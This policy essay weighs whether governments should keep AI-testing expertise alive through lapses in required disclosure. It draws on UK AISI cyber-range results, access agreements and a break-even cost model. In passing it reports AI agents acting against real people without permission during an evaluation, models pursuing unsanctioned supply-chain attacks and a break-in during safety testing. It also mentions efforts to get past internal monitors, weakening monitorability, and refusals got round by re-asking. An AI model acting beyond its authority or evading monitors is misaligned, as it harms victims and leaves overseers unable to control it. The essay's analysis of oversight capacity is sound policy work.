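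In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker ideas.

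The two results are compatible if employers reward different things. A law firm that defends companies against the government wants a formidable litigator, and it can watch one at work in court. A firm that applies for patents gains directly from a generous examiner, who decides each application largely alone. AI evaluators resemble patent examiners in that their future employers are the companies whose models they test. But a company that hires an evaluator, like a law firm that hires a litigator, mainly wants skill. It wants someone who finds flaws that its own staff missed, and a gentle test would not demonstrate that. CAISI also has no approval to grant. The temptation to go easy on a company would grow if an evaluator's finding could delay a release, as under the NSA's power to decide which models the federal framework covers. Agencies can reduce that temptation by having teams run tests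 that others can reproduce, so that no single person can quietly favor a company.

These studies measure how officials behave before they leave. A study of bank regulators is more useful for understanding what an agency can do after they have left. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced careers from a large collection of public résumés. Regulators left for private jobs in greater numbers during economic booms, and the better educated had shorter spells in government. They also left more often when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that private employers hired them for their skill rather than for favors. If AI follows this pattern, the government will have the most trouble keeping evaluators when the industry is growing fastest. Models also change most at those times, so that is when the agency most needs people who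 understand them.

An agency can't solve this by barring the door, because it also needs recruits from companies, such as CAISI's four-day director, Collin Burns.

### Why each loss tends to bring the other

The Kansas City move is the clearest evidence of what staff loss does by itself. It halved the agency's discretionary research for about two years, but work with a legal deadline continued, so outsiders still received the routine reports. The equivalent for an AI testing office would be to keep running its standard benchmarks on each new model but stop designing new ones. Its published output might look the same for a year while its tests became too easy to show whether a model had a dangerous ability.

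However, an agency that loses expert staff usually soon loses information too. Some information reaches an agency only because an outsider trusts a particular official, as with the ransomware tips. Other information comes only if an official knows to ask for it. The FAA, for example, did not ask how long test pilots took to respond. An agency can lose both kinds of information while every reporting rule remains in force.

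When required reports stop, an agency also has a harder time justifying its experts' posts in its budget, as happened with the chemical inspectors. The experts who remain must then rely more on what companies volunteer, with fewer colleagues who can tell whether it is complete. Fixing the problem would require restoring both the reports and the staff.

CISA may soon be a test case. A 2022 law will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the agency, and in September 2026 CISA was finalizing the detailed rule. It would then receive more required information than ever, with about a third fewer people than at the start of 2025. If the reports pile up unread, a lack of expertise was holding the agency back. If the recruits now awaiting clearance learn quickly from the reports, required disclosure can help rebuild an agency as well as inform it.

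## Can voluntary access and outside experts replace required disclosure?

No law has ever required companies to give the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) anything, so it could not have the kind of lapse that ended American reporting in 2025. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it relies on developers' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation. If such an office can still become expert, required disclosure may matter less for expertise than its supporters think.

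### What British testers learn without legal powers

UK AISI evaluated more than 30 frontier models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. OpenAI and Anthropic list several of these findings in their safety reports, which suggests developers find the tests useful.

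Some of the institute's most detailed results come from cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. A complete attack on one range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

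The Last Ones contained a weak route planted for models to find, so a model's success there was limited evidence of how it would do on real networks. UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has no planted route and uses many recommended defenses, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

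| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

UK AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore show what the model can do, which is more than a customer could do with the public version against a company watching for intruders. Twelve runs are also a small sample. A model with an 80 percent chance of success on each run would still succeed in all twelve about 7 percent of the time.

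Even so, a required report would hardly have produced this knowledge. Under the 2023 executive order, OpenAI would have sent Washington the results of its own red-teaming. UK AISI built the network itself, so it could check OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Its results supported that judgment. The NCSC then warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organizations. In Washington, by contrast, CAISI's tests of Fable 5 seem to have had little effect on the export controls.

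Access to successive models also lets testers see trends. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used UK AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that let people oversee AI agents, and found that many are weakening.

The testers have also learned from an accident of their own. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission during a routine cyber evaluation. In October its staff described the security changes they had made and published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. Staff could have learned from a company's written summary that such behavior was possible, but reading it would have given them no practice in containing it.

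### How an access agreement works

Under a voluntary access agreement, the developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and lets testers send it questions. The two sides first agree on the scope. UK AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand harm from AI. AISI's expanded agreement with Google DeepMind, from December 2025, is a memorandum on joint research.

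How much testers can do depends largely on how long they have access to a model. UK AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, roughly a week before OpenAI launched the model. At the median speed, 12 consecutive runs of Zero Energy would have taken nearly eight days, so the testers must have run several at once. Many outside evaluators could not do that. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage limit.

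Both sides want confidentiality, because the developer does not want rivals to learn about an unreleased model and the testers do not want the developer to train on their questions. Until late 2025, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. It has since published more, but the public learned of the Zero Energy results only after GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale.

Either side can end a voluntary access arrangement without breaking a law. This may tempt testers to be gentle with developers. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". UK AISI's recent experience is mildly reassuring. On September 28 it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and six weeks later it was testing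 the next Astra model before release. But a national institute has more standing than a small nonprofit, so other testers may have to be more careful.

The developer also decides which models testers see, and testing before release misses any model that the company does not plan to release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports his argument, since OpenAI's models carried it out during safety testing. UK AISI has had some access to companies' internal systems, and that same month it described its attempts to get past frontier developers' internal monitors. But it could do this only with companies that agreed, and officials learn little from this work about which models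 a company is running, or for what.

### Seventeen days without new models

Voluntary access faced a serious test in September 2026. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on September 9 that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, the first time it had done so with a model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

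On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies", which implies no fault in the British tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

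The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) summarizes an October 11 Telegraph report that the administration then dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The White House may have made its request before the first report, which could explain the missing Mythos 5.1 test. Anthropic could also have had its own reasons, such as regarding 5.1 as a small update to Mythos 5, which UK AISI had already tested.

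The hold was too short to erode anyone's skills, and UK AISI's staff kept publishing through it, but they lost information about particular models. Mythos 5.1 went on sale without a British assessment, which leaves a gap in any comparison of successive Anthropic models. The published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, although AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects tests of other companies' models to follow.

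The Brennan Center backs the charge that the American framework is voluntary in name only, arguing that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation for releasing a model without government approval. In February 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The export controls on Fable 5 followed in June, and Transformer reports that the administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it.

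Pressure of this kind may help American testers, but it can also take access away from testers in other countries, as it did in September. If British law had required developers to submit models, the White House could still have made its request, but it would have been asking OpenAI and Anthropic to break an ally's law. The companies would also have had a legal reason to refuse.

### Practice on open-weight models

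UK AISI's staff could keep working through a much longer interruption by testing open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On the main test, 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On another test, The Last Ones, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

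Practicing on open models is cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. An office could rehearse an attack ten times with DeepSeek for about $12, and its staff would practice most of the skills that fade without use, including elicitation, repairing the range and analyzing the scores. UK AISI did little elicitation for its comparison and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly as a result, so an office that wants practice in elicitation would have to do more of it than UK AISI did.

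Open-weight models give testers much less practice in breaking safeguards than closed models do. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them and screen their questions with separate filters, but none of these safeguards works on a downloaded copy. When DeepSeek's model refused a few of the hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again. An evaluator who spent two years testing open-weight models would be poorly prepared for a filter like the one Anthropic trained for Fable 5.

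The lag can also badly mislead an office when capabilities jump. With a gap of four to seven months, staff who relied on downloadable models in December 2026 would have seen roughly what closed models could do between May and August. GPT-5.6 Sol, from about then, failed the Zero Energy range in every attempt. The staff would probably have reported that no model had beaten the range, while two OpenAI models were beating it in every completed run. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

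Government staff can practice on open-weight models without anyone's permission, because developers can't recall weights they have published. But publishing new models is voluntary too. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI stopped publishing their best weights, the staff would be practicing on increasingly outdated models.

### Private evaluators and federal research centers

Governments can also borrow expertise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" tier. (The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones,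 so the difficulty labels are only approximate.)

Irregular therefore agrees with UK AISI that there was a large jump between the two models. Irregular's test can also still measure improvement in the next model, whereas the success rate on Zero Energy can no longer rise, and the two Astra models differ there only in time and cost. A government that has several independent sets of tests is less likely to find that all of them have become outdated at once.

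Keeping such tests hard is expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, another evaluation company, for a tougher version of a popular cyber benchmark, one requiring models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Private evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so hiring them does not remove that dependence.

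A government can also build tests jointly with a company, as CAISI and Scale AI did with DualChem under a cooperative research agreement. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government still has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself. That work requires staff who understand how a chemistry score relates to a real danger.

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) recommends building private or foreign alternatives to key government functions in case federal capacity collapses. Vaintrob also warns that a government without experienced staff, or the ability to oversee partnerships, becomes more vulnerable to private influence. Outside experts are valuable as a reserve, but an agency that has lost its own experts will struggle to choose good contractors or notice when their work is poor.

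The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more permanent arrangement. It objects that, under the June executive order, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for covered models and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centers under long-term government contracts; examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

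Several of the objections to private evaluators do not apply to the research centers. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they work with the agencies that run the federal framework. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies they would assess. They employ their own staff, so they need not follow federal pay scales. People also move between the centers and government. Chris Fall, for example, came to CAISI from MITRE, which runs one of the centers on the proposal's list.

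The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable. Time is the harder constraint, because the government has access to a new model for at most 30 days. Developers would also still choose whether to submit their models. A research center would examine submitted models for the cyber abilities the order covers, and would learn nothing about models that companies kept internal.

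### Companies' own safety reports

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a safety report describing the tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. Officials can read the report without any agreement with the developer, and a good one helps them decide what to test first.

Readers can't easily tell what such a report leaves out. The documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, for example, contain no findings from CAISI, which could mean that CAISI's testers found nothing or that they reported in confidence. A report can also omit an outside tester's section entirely, as must have happened with British testing of Mythos 5.1.

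Companies also normally publish a safety report only when they release the product, which is too late for an agency to prepare. California now requires large developers to publish some of this information on release, so they can't choose to stop. But no company would willingly publish in detail the more sensitive facts that developers had to report in 2024, such as planned training runs and how they guard a model's weights.

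### Which parts of capacity survive

| Substitute | People | Tools | Access | Routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreements | Kept in practice on current models | Renewed, because staff see which tests fail | Good near release, poor for internal models | Kept up, including handling of incidents |
| Open-weight models | Kept in practice, except at breaking safeguards | Maintained, but aimed at older abilities | Some months behind | Mostly kept up |
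| Private evaluators and research centers | Kept outside government | New tests, at high cost | Depends on developers | Kept by the contractor |
| Public safety reports | Little practice | None | Company's own account, at release | Reading and comparing reports |

Voluntary agreements develop officials' skill at testing models at least as well as required reports would, and probably better. But neither voluntary access nor outside experts give officials the same facts about every developer, including facts a company would rather keep private. Without that information, staff gradually lose the ability to judge it or, as may have happened at BIS, never acquire that ability. An office could be excellent at finding weaknesses in finished models without knowing what to ask about a training run.

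The substitutes also fail together more often than you would expect from a list of them. A developer that fell out with governments could stop giving UK AISI, CAISI and private evaluators access to its unreleased models in the same week, and cut its next safety report to the legal minimum. The testers would then have only its released products and any models they could download from other companies.

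## Is it better to keep capacity alive or rebuild it later?

Testing agreements, open-weight models and contractors can keep a government's experts in practice after companies stop having to report, but the government has to keep paying those experts. A finance ministry might prefer to close the office, save the money and hire again when the need returns. Whether that is sensible depends on how long a new team takes to build, what it costs, and how much harm the country suffers in the meantime. Britain built an AI testing team from almost nothing in about a year, which is evidence for rebuilding later. But the United States stopped making a material for its nuclear warheads and later found that it no longer knew how, which is a reason to keep the experts it has.

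### Why a government might wait

Know-how about AI goes out of date quickly. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models succeeded at under 9 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50 percent in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks they can complete unaided doubles roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would increase about 180-fold in five years. If a model could work alone for ten minutes at the start of a five-year lapse, its successors could work alone for 30 hours by the end. Tests and habits developed for the earlier model would be nearly useless by then, and a government that had paid to preserve them would have wasted its money.

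The knowledge also survives elsewhere, because AI companies, universities and nonprofit evaluators keep training people whether or not a government employs any. Someone hired from a laboratory in 2030 would know the methods in use then. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, describes several ways to hire such people quickly. Agencies can skip most of the usual hiring procedures for technical AI jobs until 2028, and can borrow staff from universities and federally funded research centers while sharing the cost. The U.S. Tech Force, announced in December 2025, offers one- and two-year technical posts to cohorts of 1,000 people. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month.

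Governments also find money more easily in a crisis. Britain committed £100 million to its AI taskforce in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million (about $161 million) for UK AISI. That equals two years of the £60 million annual budget that the science department, DSIT, had planned for the institute up to 2029/30.

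An office with too little to do is also a hazard. Its staff have every reason to find work that justifies their posts, and politicians may find other uses for it. The America First Policy Institute worries that a future administration could make CAISI work on diversity initiatives. Critics of the current administration could say something similar about the new mission that CAISI received in June 2025. If a government closes the office and later founds another, it can at least choose a purpose that suits the new situation. (The think tank itself draws the opposite conclusion. It wants Congress to write CAISI's mission into law and give it $50 million to $100 million a year.)

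### Why a government might keep its experts

A government with money can hire technical skill faster than it can build working relationships. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as the kind that people can store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means". A government can recover that kind from a file, but a skilled new recruit still does not know which NSA official will act on an odd test result, or which engineer at a developer will explain it honestly. The ransomware researchers who sent their tips to one man at CISA had learned to trust him over years.

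There may also be no time to rebuild. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that if AI systems take over most AI research, AI abilities could improve "quickly and with limited warning", and that in the most worrying scenarios a jump as large as the one that came with Mythos could arrive every week or even every day. IFP admits that the evidence for any such acceleration is limited, but its argument for preparing requires only a jump that arrives faster than a government can hire.

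An agency can lose the ability to hire well. Officials who know little about a field have to judge applicants and contractors by reputation and confidence. They are most likely to make mistakes when AI is in the news, because more people then claim to be experts.

An office that keeps testing also builds a record that nobody can fully recreate later. AISI drew on two years of its own tests for its first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025. An office founded in 2030 could still download and test old open-weight models, but it could not test closed models that their developers had withdrawn. It would have to rely on the companies' own figures for how fast those models had improved.

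### From one researcher to sixteen models

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth started as chair of what became UK AISI in June 2023, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its parent department was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years' experience in the field. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the new body was then called, measured its progress by its researchers' combined experience and published the figure every few months.

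| Date | Time since June 2023 | Research team | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Start | One researcher, 3 years' experience | None |
| September 2023 | 11 weeks | More than 50 years' combined experience | First partnerships with outside testers |
| October 2023 | 18 weeks | 150 years | Demonstrations ready for an international summit |
| February 2024 | Almost 8 months | 23 technical researchers, 168 years | First pre-deployment tests under way |
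| May 2024 | 11 months | More than 30 technical researchers | First published results |
| November 2024 | 17 months | Not stated | 16 models evaluated |

It is impressive that the team was examining unreleased models within eight months and that it hired people whom outsiders thought a government could never get. One potential recruit told Hogarth in July 2023 that the taskforce might find some good people but probably never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined about six months later, as Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute*. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) had explained its approach to hiring: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

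It is less clear when the tests became useful. The institute's first published results came from an April 2024 exercise on publicly available models. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked on these models. Outside researchers had been demonstrating jailbreaks since at least 2023. The institute's earlier work on unreleased models may have been more valuable, but it kept those results private. Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that building its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours. By November 2024, it could run several testing exercises at once. A fair estimate is therefore that the institute took eight months to first test unreleased models and about a year and a half to provide a dependable service.

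The combined-experience figure counts the years people had spent in AI, mostly in companies and universities, and is a weak measure of how well they could test a model for a government. It rose fiftyfold in the first 18 weeks but by only 18 years in the following three months, partly because the taskforce had already made its easiest hires. Some early recruits also left. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the research program, returned to university work after six months.

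### What the British team drew on

Britain built its team quickly because other organizations had already developed most of the expertise it needed. The first researchers came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several nonprofits. ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and became a partner. So did Trail of Bits, a security firm whose project leader had run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partner organizations.

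The taskforce also had powerful supporters. Several developers had promised early access in June 2023, and nine companies agreed at the November summit to let governments test their next models before and after release. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and knew how to get things done in the civil service. The head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board alongside leading AI researchers, who could tell the government which applicants were any good. That partly answers the worry about choosing experts. The taskforce needed only one junior researcher, a well-connected chair and a few famous advisers to get started.

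A government rebuilding a closed office would have some advantages that Britain lacked when it started. Ilott and Leung wrote that there had been "no playbook" for such an institute, but there is one now. UK AISI has also published Inspect, the software it wrote for running evaluations, so a new office could download it in minutes instead of writing its own.

An agency that closed its testing office in 2027 and advertised again in 2030 would have a serious disadvantage in recruiting, because it would be appealing to the friends and former colleagues of the people it had let go. Even if the mission were the same, fewer people would believe that the government was committed to it. Britain did not have this problem in 2023, because its government had never dismissed an AI evaluator. The Department of Agriculture did refill its posts after the move to Kansas City, but it took two to three years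 and ended up with mostly inexperienced staff. Security clearances can add months, as CISA's recruits found in 2026.

The American experience suggests that Britain was unusually fast, even for a first attempt. CAISI took nine or ten months after its founding to sign its first testing agreements. The America First Policy Institute estimates that CAISI has received $30 million in total since 2024 and has 20 to 30 full-time staff, whereas AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

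Even the British pace would have been too slow for the events of 2026. If a government with no testers had started building in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and had matched Britain month for month, it would be starting its first pre-deployment tests now, in December. It would have missed the June order on frontier models, the export controls on Fable 5 and the whole development of GPT-6.2 Astra. So the objection that a crisis leaves no time to rebuild is a strong one. But CAISI existed throughout, had tested Fable 5, and still seems to have had little influence on the decision. A government that keeps its experts can get good advice in a crisis, but it may still ignore that advice.

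The other arguments for waiting are weaker. Britain's October 2026 package funded new bodies, including a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, but its money for testing frontier models went to UK AISI, which already existed. In the United States, alarm over Mythos led to an executive order that gave the NSA the leading technical role, but CAISI's appropriation stayed small. There is also little sign that idle offices become bloated. CISA's chemical security staff found useful voluntary work after their law lapsed, and still lost most of their posts.

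### Nuclear weapons after the last test

The best evidence for keeping capacity alive comes from nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that much of the skill of making a bomb exists "in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They concluded that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented, and a country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

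The early history supports this. The same two writers recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still did not explode their copy until 1949. However, anyone rebuilding the bomb would know that it worked, which the first designers did not, and would have far better computers.

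Some scholars would welcome the loss of expertise in nuclear weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the loss of materials, institutions and the beliefs that sustain them.

The United States chose to keep its nuclear weapons expertise alive. It carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992 and then set up a stockpile stewardship program, under which the weapons laboratories study aging warheads with supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The program cost around $4.5 billion a year in the late 1990s. Designers who had learned by predicting a test's result and then watching the test did not adjust easily. Since the mid-1990s the laboratories' directors have advised each year that the weapons do not need a new test.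 This is somewhat reassuring, but only a test could settle whether today's designers are as good as their predecessors.

Even the well-funded U.S. nuclear weapons program lost most of its knowledge of how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank. The material is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989, but the government needed more when it decided to refurbish the W76. GAO reported in March 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The resulting problems delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year and added $69 million to the cost.

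Better records would not have been enough. According to a 2009 Los Alamos account, engineers followed the old process and still got faulty material. They eventually found that the process depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, which modern suppliers removed by cleaning the ingredient more thoroughly. The workers of the 1980s could not have recorded this because they did not know it.

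Something similar could happen to an AI test. Suppose an office finds in 2025 that a model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and a new team repeats the test on a successor model in 2030. If the old result depended on a time limit or tool setting that nobody thought important, the two scores will not be comparable, and the new team may not know why. Saved code protects against some of this, and Inspect records many such settings automatically.

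The Fogbank figures offer some support for rebuilding later, although people usually tell the story as a warning against letting skills lapse. Nineteen years passed between the end of production and the first refurbished warheads in 2008. Spread over those years, the $69 million overrun comes to about $3.6 million a year, which probably would not have kept a secret production line open. However, the overrun excludes what the agency had already planned to spend on restarting production, and nobody needed the warheads urgently. In a military crisis, a year's delay might have cost far more than $69 million. Still, the program could repair the gap in its knowledge at a price that a nuclear power could easily afford.

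Two differences between nuclear weapons and frontier AI weaken the comparison, and both favor rebuilding. The W76 warhead had the same design in 2008 as in 1988, so old skills kept their value for decades, while AI skills go out of date faster. Only a few government laboratories know how to design a warhead, so a government that loses its designers has nowhere else to look, but it can find AI experts outside government. The AI knowledge most like the lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in the W76, is limited to how an office's own tests behave, who can be trusted to explain a result, and what earlier models did.

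### A break-even calculation

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides are disagreeing about. It uses six quantities:

- c is the cost of keeping the office for a year.
- T is the length of the lapse in years.
- p is the chance that the government will need the expertise during the lapse.
- R is the cost of rebuilding the office.
- D is the delay, in years, before a rebuilt office is useful.
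- L is the loss the country suffers in each year that it needs the expertise and lacks it.

Keeping the office costs cT. Closing it saves that money but leaves an expected cost of p(R + LD), because with probability p the government has to pay for rebuilding and bear the losses of the delay. Keeping is therefore cheaper when

cT < p(R + LD)

The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them. They are a five-year lapse (T = 5), a 50% chance that the government will need the capacity (p = 0.5), a rebuilding cost of $60 million and a delay of 18 months. The rebuilding cost is about what UK AISI spends in eight months, and the delay is roughly how long Britain took to get a dependable service.

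CAISI's appropriation is about $10 million a year, so keeping an office of that size through the five-year lapse costs about $50 million. That is less than 0.5 × (60 + 1.5L) if L is more than about $27 million. IFP's proposed minimum for CAISI is $84 million a year for 184 staff, or $420 million over five years. Keeping an office that large is worth the cost only if L exceeds $520 million.

The answer depends heavily on p and D. The table gives the yearly loss, in millions of dollars, above which keeping capacity alive costs less than rebuilding it, with T and R unchanged.

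| Chance of need | $10m office, D = 0.5 | $10m office, D = 1.5 | $10m office, D = 3 | $84m office, D = 0.5 | $84m office, D = 1.5 | $84m office, D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 880 | 293 | 147 | 8,280 | 2,760 | 1,380 |
| 25% | 280 | 93 | 47 | 3,240 | 1,080 | 540 |
| 50% | 80 | 27 | 13 | 1,560 | 520 | 260 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 813 | 271 | 136 |

The threshold is zero for a $10 million office whenever p is above five in six. The office is then worth keeping even if its absence does no harm, because the government is so likely to have to pay for rebuilding. At the British pace to first tests, with D at eight months and p at 50 percent, the thresholds become $60 million for the small office and $1.17 billion for the large one. Anyone who believes that a government can match that pace therefore has good reason to doubt that a large idle office is worth keeping.

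The nearest available figure for L comes from CISA, which estimated that its ransomware warnings saved victims more than $9 billion in a little under three years. Those warnings are a different kind of work, and the estimate may be too high, but even a tenth of it would be about $330 million a year. A loss of that size would easily justify the small office but not the large one, while the full $9 billion would justify both. The decision about a large office therefore depends on whether to believe an agency's estimate of its own value, which is a weak basis for spending $420 million.

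The calculation favors the small office by assuming that 20 or 30 people could do everything a rebuilt office would do. In practice, a government would have to expand a small office in a crisis and might not heed its advice. If the small office saved only half the rebuilding cost and prevented only half the losses, keeping it would pay when L exceeded about $93 million instead of $27 million. L could still easily exceed the higher figure if the ransomware estimate is even a rough guide.

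The formula also includes the cost of all five years, even if the need arises in the second. A government that reviews the decision each year should compare one year's cost with one year's risk. A 50 percent chance of need over five years is about 13 percent a year, so keeping the office for one more year is worthwhile if c is less than 0.13(R + LD). This lowers the thresholds to about $12 million for the small office and $390 million for the large one.

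### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the value of an office's work in quiet years. The America First Policy Institute argues that even a small team following AI trends could have foreseen the industry's demand for electricity years before it became a shortage, giving the government time to prepare. The institute makes this claim in hindsight, and plenty of people outside government did see the shortage coming. But an office that advises on purchasing and writes testing guidance between emergencies earns back part of its cost, which lowers the threshold.

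The formula also assumes that a government that decides to keep an office will keep funding it. If it stops partway, as CISA did with its chemical inspectors, it pays to maintain the office and then pays again to rebuild it. If officials expect a budget cut in the third year, they may be better off closing the office at once and spending a little on good records, or moving the experts somewhere less likely to be cut.

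Using a single figure for L hides the possibility of a rare disaster. Suppose that each year without testers there were a 1 percent chance of an AI-enabled attack that did $50 billion of damage and that good testers would have prevented. That alone would add $500 million to L, nearly enough to justify the $84 million office. Nobody can say with any confidence whether the chance is 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and people who disagree about keeping experts often disagree about this number. Some of the damage might also be impossible to repair.

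Finally, rebuilding starts only when somebody in government notices the need, and experts are the most likely to notice. Anthropic discussed Mythos's hacking skills with government officials before it announced the model in April 2026, but no federal rule required it to. If it had said nothing and kept the model for its own use, a government without testers would have started rebuilding later, perhaps only after an attack.

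## What arrangements keep expertise alive through a lapse?

Experts can warn a government during a lapse only if their office is still open and they have kept their skills current. No law guarantees either at CAISI. Congress had never formally authorized the center as of a June 2026 FedScoop article, so a Commerce Secretary could change its mission or close it without a vote in Congress. Most proposals to protect it therefore start with a statute.

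### Writing the office into law

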